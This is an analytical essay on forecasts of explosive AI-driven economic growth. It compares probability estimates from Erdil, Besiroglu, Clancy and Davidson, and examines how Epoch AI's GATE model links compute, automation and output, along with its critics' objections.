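Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing automation. A robot may have to learn an undocumented job as slowly as a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and viewers have limited time for films. Many professions require licences. Companies would also use some of the new intelligence to compete with each other, for example in advertising, without producing more. Industries that escaped all these problems would shrink as a share of the economy as their products became cheap.

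Besiroglu suggested speeding up research by running experiments in parallel. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying a new design the next year. Simulations could replace other experiments. Besiroglu also expected the economic gains to create pressure to remove regulations. Clancy found many of these replies speculative and noted that the ones about politics assume AI is already powerful. That pressure wouldn't build if bottlenecks kept AI from becoming powerful.

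Clancy did not think any one bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but thought several together might. The review considers objections one at a time, so it can easily miss this combined effect. Suppose growth would be 60 percent with no obstacles, and three obstacles each cut it by a quarter. Any one of them alone would leave growth at 45 percent, but all three together would reduce it to about 25 percent. Clancy did not estimate the size of the real effects, so the argument does not establish a figure as low as 10 percent. Besiroglu ended the debate by suggesting a range of 25 to 75 percent.

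### How the odds combine

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI becomes able to do most or all economic tasks in that time. On their scale, the phrase means a probability of 33 to 66 percent. They call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

In their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will *both* happen by the end of the century. If the chance of explosive growth given such AI is at most 66 percent, this joint estimate requires the chance of such AI to be at least 76 percent. If the conditional chance were exactly 50 percent, such AI would have to be certain to arrive. Besiroglu's figures in the debate are consistent with the joint estimate, since an 80 percent chance of such AI this century and a 65 percent chance of explosive growth if it arrives give 52 percent.

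The individual ratings do not lead to "about as likely as not" in any obvious way. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be

(1 − p)^5 × (1 − q)^4

where p is the chance that each "unlikely" objection blocks it and q is the same for each "very unlikely" one.

| p | q | Chance that none blocks growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 57% |
| 12% | 1.5% | 50% |
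| 20% | 5% | 27% |
| 25% | 5% | 19% |
| 33% | 10% | 9% |

Values near the middle of each range give a result of 27 percent. Slightly higher values bring it below 20 percent, a figure the authors call unreasonable.

The authors reach a higher figure because they think the objections are correlated. If many AI systems working together are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around scarce materials, difficult research and stubborn tasks. If they aren't, several objections may hold at once. Several objections also depend on tasks being poor substitutes for one another, so they tend to hold or fail together. When objections hold in the same cases, there are more cases in which nothing blocks growth.

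Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak at solving problems. Let p and q be 5 and 1 percent if it is strong, and 35 and 9 percent if it is weak. The averages are still 20 and 5 percent, but the chance that nothing blocks growth rises from 27 to 41 percent. To reach 50 percent this way, p would have to fall to 1 percent and q to zero when AI is strong. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on whether AI turns out strong or weak.

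The authors' reasoning works well for engineering problems but less well for regulation. Stronger AI would give governments more to gain by allowing it, but it would also frighten more people, and the authors say that visible failures could scare people into action. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence because of what it could do. If regulation becomes more likely as the technical obstacles get weaker, the objections are less likely to hold at the same time, and the chance that at least one of them blocks growth is higher.

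Davidson put the overall chance of explosive growth beginning before 2100 at about 30 percent. This looks lower than the review's estimate, but it is not conditional on AI. Davidson estimated a chance of about 45 percent that AI able to do any job a top human worker could do remotely would arrive by 2080. Given such AI, the estimate was an 80 percent chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The chance of explosive growth given such AI was therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, and the overall chance was 0.45 × 0.6, or 27 percent. Adding about one percentage point for explosive growth without such AI gives 28 percent, which Davidson rounded to 30.

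| Estimate | If the AI arrives | Overall, by 2100 | What counts as explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 33–66% | About 50% | One year above 30% |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | 65% | 52% (implied) | About 20% a year for a decade |
| Clancy, in the debate | 10–20% | Not given | About 20% a year for a decade |
| Davidson | About 60% | About 30% | Over 30% a year per person for more than a decade |

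Davidson's conditional estimate is therefore within the review's range, even though it refers to a much longer surge. The overall estimates differ mainly because Davidson was less confident that the AI would arrive. Davidson also warned that the overall figure might have been as low as 15 percent or as high as 60 on a different day.

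## How does the GATE model work, and how far can its predictions be trusted?

GATE simulates the feedback loop between AI spending, automation and output year by year from 2025. Its scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they can't show how likely the model's assumptions are to hold.

### From a dollar to a digital worker

In GATE, investment in AI can buy chips or pay for research into better chips or software. The model multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the software to get effective compute. Better software therefore makes every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs help only when someone buys new chips.

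Epoch AI's documentation gives default values for each step of the model. Each year at first, chips do 27.5 percent more computing per dollar and software becomes 70 percent more efficient. Progress slows as chips approach 100,000 times their 2025 efficiency and software approaches 10,000 times its own.

Buying chips quickly costs extra, because suppliers have to build new factories and data centres. If new chips add a fraction x to the existing stock in a year, the cost of a dollar's worth of chips is

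((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x) dollars

Adding 30 percent to the stock costs $2.30 for each dollar's worth of chips, and adding 100 percent costs $10. At the default starting values of 10^28 FLOP a year of computing and $200 billion a year of spending on chips, the implied cost is almost $16.

Those values look wrong. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 16 million H100s, could do 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, fifty times GATE's figure for the start of that year. Sales had reached a pace of about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, and at that pace the formula would multiply the cost by 12. Yet the largest AI data centre cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, less than twice the price GATE assumes before adding the extra cost. Computing power has therefore been much cheaper to expand than the model implies.

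GATE divides effective compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do harder tasks. Running AI for longer on a task has a similar effect, up to a limit where 100,000 times as much compute on the task can make up for a training run about 300 times too small.

The remaining computing runs digital workers. One digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, and 10^24 for the hardest. At 2025 chip prices, the hardware costs $32 for the task in the middle of the range and $1 million for the hardest. A task needs up to 100,000 times more computing when AI can do it only by running for longer, but this amount falls as training runs grow. By the estimate the review uses, about 83 percent of tasks eventually need less computing than the human brain does. AI work on those tasks can therefore become very abundant,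 and the other tasks then limit output.

GATE combines people and digital workers into total labour, using the task formula with a default ρ of −0.65. Output is proportional to this labour^0.65 × capital^0.35. Some output goes to consumption and ordinary capital such as buildings, and the rest is reinvested in AI.

### How computing power becomes automation

The automation rule connects the size of the largest training run to the unautomated share of tasks, u. With the default values, it is approximately

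u = 0.9 × (36.5 − log₁₀ C) / 6

for C between 10^30.5 and 10^36.5. C is the effective compute used in training, including the boost from running AI for longer. Below that range AI does 10 percent of tasks, and above it AI can do all of them. Within the range, each tenfold increase in C automates another 15 percent of tasks.

The level for full automation comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparison of AI training with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. The starting level is the level training would reach after about a decade at current trends, and Epoch AI acknowledges the evidence for it is weak.

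This table shows how much the largest training run would have to grow from its size in early 2025, assuming AI also runs for as long as the model allows. The last two columns show the most that automation could raise combined labour input, even with unlimited AI work on the automated tasks.

| Tasks automated | Growth in training run | Labour ceiling if workers move | Labour ceiling if they stay put |
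|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,300 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 93,000 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 2 million times | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 100% | 200 million times | None | None |

Partial automation can therefore have large effects. If half of all tasks are automated and people work on the other half, labour input can rise almost sixfold. Output would about triple with today's buildings and machines, and rise further as the economy added more of them.

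### The planner

A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision in GATE. Each year it divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides computing power between training and running AI. It makes these choices to give an average household the most satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting future satisfaction by about 5 percent a year. By default it knows in advance exactly how much computing power it will take to automate each task.

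According to the technical paper on *GATE*, using a planner avoids arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. But without markets, the model has no wages, prices or interest rates to check against real-world data.

GATE also assumes that enough computing eventually automates every task, including physical ones, and that AI needs no robots to do them. Total factor productivity stays constant in the model, so AI doesn't invent better medicines or production methods. This leaves out the review's argument that increasing returns could make growth accelerate, so fast growth in GATE comes only from adding digital workers and other capital.

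GATE accounts for only some of the review's nine objections. It includes physical limits on computing, and research on chips and software gets harder as they improve. Users can slow automation by raising the amount of computing it requires, or add land as a fixed input, which the default settings leave out. They can also stop automation short of 100 percent to represent alignment failures or a preference for human work. GATE has no module for regulation, although the paper suggests that users could cap training runs. The model also omits errors in official statistics and the record of past technologies.

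### How fast the economy grows

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They had expected explosive growth, but not so long before full automation.

A simplified calculation gives similar figures. Epoch AI's documentation puts the current trend at a 100,000-fold increase in training compute per decade. Under the automation rule, that automates another 7.5 percent of tasks each year. Suppose AI then does unlimited work on those tasks, while the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. Growth over the next year would be:

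| Tasks already automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −2, workers move | ρ = −2, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 31% | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 61% | 33% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 885% | 300% | 286% | 57% |

The first column of results is close to GATE's, even though it leaves out the planner's enormous investments. Fast growth in the model therefore depends more on the automation rule and the value of ρ than on heavy spending. The figures for 90 percent are the least reliable, because the hardest tasks need the most expensive digital workers.

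Potlogea and Ho also included three optional add-ons that make the model's predictions more conservative. One makes research look less rewarding to the planner, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Another makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible. The third prevents workers from changing jobs. With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

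Two of the add-ons are weaker tests than they sound. The research add-on divides research spending by 10, but this slows progress by only 28 percent because spending has little effect on the speed of research in GATE. The other add-on makes the planner uncertain about full automation, but only for a while. The planner starts with a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, so once the economy passes that point, the planner is certain that full automation is coming.

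The remaining factor is job switching. In the simplified calculation, preventing workers from changing jobs lowers growth at 40 percent automation from 25 percent to 14 percent, already close to the 12 percent that GATE gives with all three add-ons.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks between tasks limit growth less than they had thought, and that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. The table supports this if workers can change jobs. If they can't and ρ is also −2, growth is only 10 percent with 70 percent of tasks automated. The test with all three add-ons kept ρ at −0.65, so it didn't cover this combination. However, the assumption that no one can change jobs is extreme, especially over a decade or more in which young people choose new careers.

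### Comparison with events

GATE's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, which is almost as much as the world saves in a year. In the post that launched GATE three months earlier, Epoch AI had put the figure at 20 percent and called the prediction unrealistic.

Actual spending was far lower. In late 2025, companies were buying 18 million H100-equivalents per year, which at $50,000 each would have cost $900 billion, less than 4 percent of GATE's figure. Stargate, OpenAI's plan for AI data centres and one of the largest commitments of the time, totalled $500 billion.

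The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could do all of their work after full automation. Reaching that point a few years sooner could repay a vast investment. Potlogea and Ho say real investors might hold back because they can't capture all the benefits, may expect regulation or heavy taxes, and don't know how much physical work will cost to automate. Accounting for research spillovers alone barely changes the model's investment figure, and adding the planner's uncertainty lowers it only to about 15 percent of world output.

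They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation deserves more weight, because GATE assumes a planner who knows that full automation will come and how much computing it will take. No investor knows this, so the gap is weak evidence that actual spending is too low.

In the default run, world output also grows by 23 percent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent a year. In an economy of $110 trillion, that would add about $25 trillion in one year. Potlogea and Ho call the prediction extremely unlikely. On their podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds at about one in a thousand (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025).

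Benzell estimated that people could do perhaps a quarter of all work remotely. AI would have to take over essentially all of that remote work by 2027, because there wasn't time to automate physical jobs. Similarly, GATE's own formula implies that automating a quarter of tasks would raise output by at most 33 percent if nobody changed jobs, so most of the change would have to happen within a single year.

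The 2027 figure also depends on the investment that GATE predicted from 2025 onwards, which did not happen. This is good evidence against the model's dates but much weaker evidence against the link between automation and growth, because the economy has not yet reached the levels of automation at which GATE predicts explosive growth.

Even with the most pessimistic values that the online version of GATE allowed, Benzell still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He argued that a model like this should at least allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off.

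### Disputed assumptions

Benzell and Fradkin were most doubtful about the automation rule, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to automate a given share of jobs. Fradkin raised the starting level about 40-fold, and the surge in growth came a year later. Benzell also couldn't see where the initial 10 percent came from, but the technical paper explains that it is consistent with the share of world output spent on computing and with an estimate of how much work automation displaced in the United States between 1987 and 2017. For the rest of the curve, Epoch AI offers wide ranges and lets users choose.

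They also objected to using one value of ρ for every pair of tasks. Some pairs, such as trimming hedges and driving a bus, may substitute for each other quite well, while other tasks are useless without each other. Benzell recommended a lower ρ than the average pair would suggest, because a few essential tasks can hold back everything else. The paper on *GATE* concedes that the real relationships between tasks are more complex and will change as AI improves. It also notes that GATE has no separate consumer goods, so it leaves out bottlenecks between products.

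Law and custom could delay automation even where AI can do the work. The paper mentions rules that reserve certain work for lawyers and judges, and says that later versions of the model may include such limits. Benzell wanted the model to have settings for regulation and government budgets. Without them, GATE can't show how much a particular law would slow growth.

GATE also leaves out robots, which is a more basic omission. Benzell pointed out that full automation would mean replacing most of the world's existing equipment. Fradkin compared the task with the switch to electric cars, which is still far from complete. Epoch AI accepts that leaving out robots is unrealistic, but the technical paper says there are no good measurements of the value of physical work or the cost of automating it. The omission matters less for the first tasks AI automates if those are mostly office work.

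The planner may also invest differently from real people. Rival companies train similar models, so Benzell would divide the training figures by five because there are five leading laboratories. Automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell had advised the developers to let users set the saving rate. Fradkin was less concerned, since economists often use a single representative household, and thought the model was mainly useful for giving economists and technologists a common set of assumptions to argue about.

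Other critics think GATE is too cautious. Fradkin noted that automation in the model produces no new inventions, and Epoch AI agrees in the technical paper that this may make its growth figures too low. Epoch AI kept TFP constant partly because growth could accelerate without limit if AI also sped up research in general. The model's planner could not then compare paths that all led to infinite consumption.

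Some AI researchers expect AI to improve its own software so quickly that capabilities surge before the economy has grown much. Potlogea and Ho say this can't happen in GATE, where software can become many times more efficient within a year only if the economy grows by something like 1,000 percent a year.

The default values for software research also conflict. The documentation sets the return to software research, r, at 1.25 and says that progress can accelerate if r stays above 1. But the technical paper sets λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32, which makes r only 0.44. The paper starts from a λ of 0.4 and lowers it because extra money doesn't buy proportionately more research labour. That is reasonable for human researchers, who are scarce, but less so for AI researchers that a company can copy. With λ at 0.4, r would be back at 1.25. GATE provides little evidence against a software surge because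 its settings largely rule one out.

Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both sides supports moderate confidence. They reject estimates below 1 percent and above 99 percent for the chance that growth above 30 percent is possible this century. But almost any model between two extremes would attract criticism from both sides, so such criticism is little evidence of GATE's accuracy. Their better argument is that a standard growth model produces rapid growth under a wide range of settings once AI can replace labour. Confident sceptics would have to explain which of the model's assumptions fails, and its omissions of robots and regulation are two plausible candidates.
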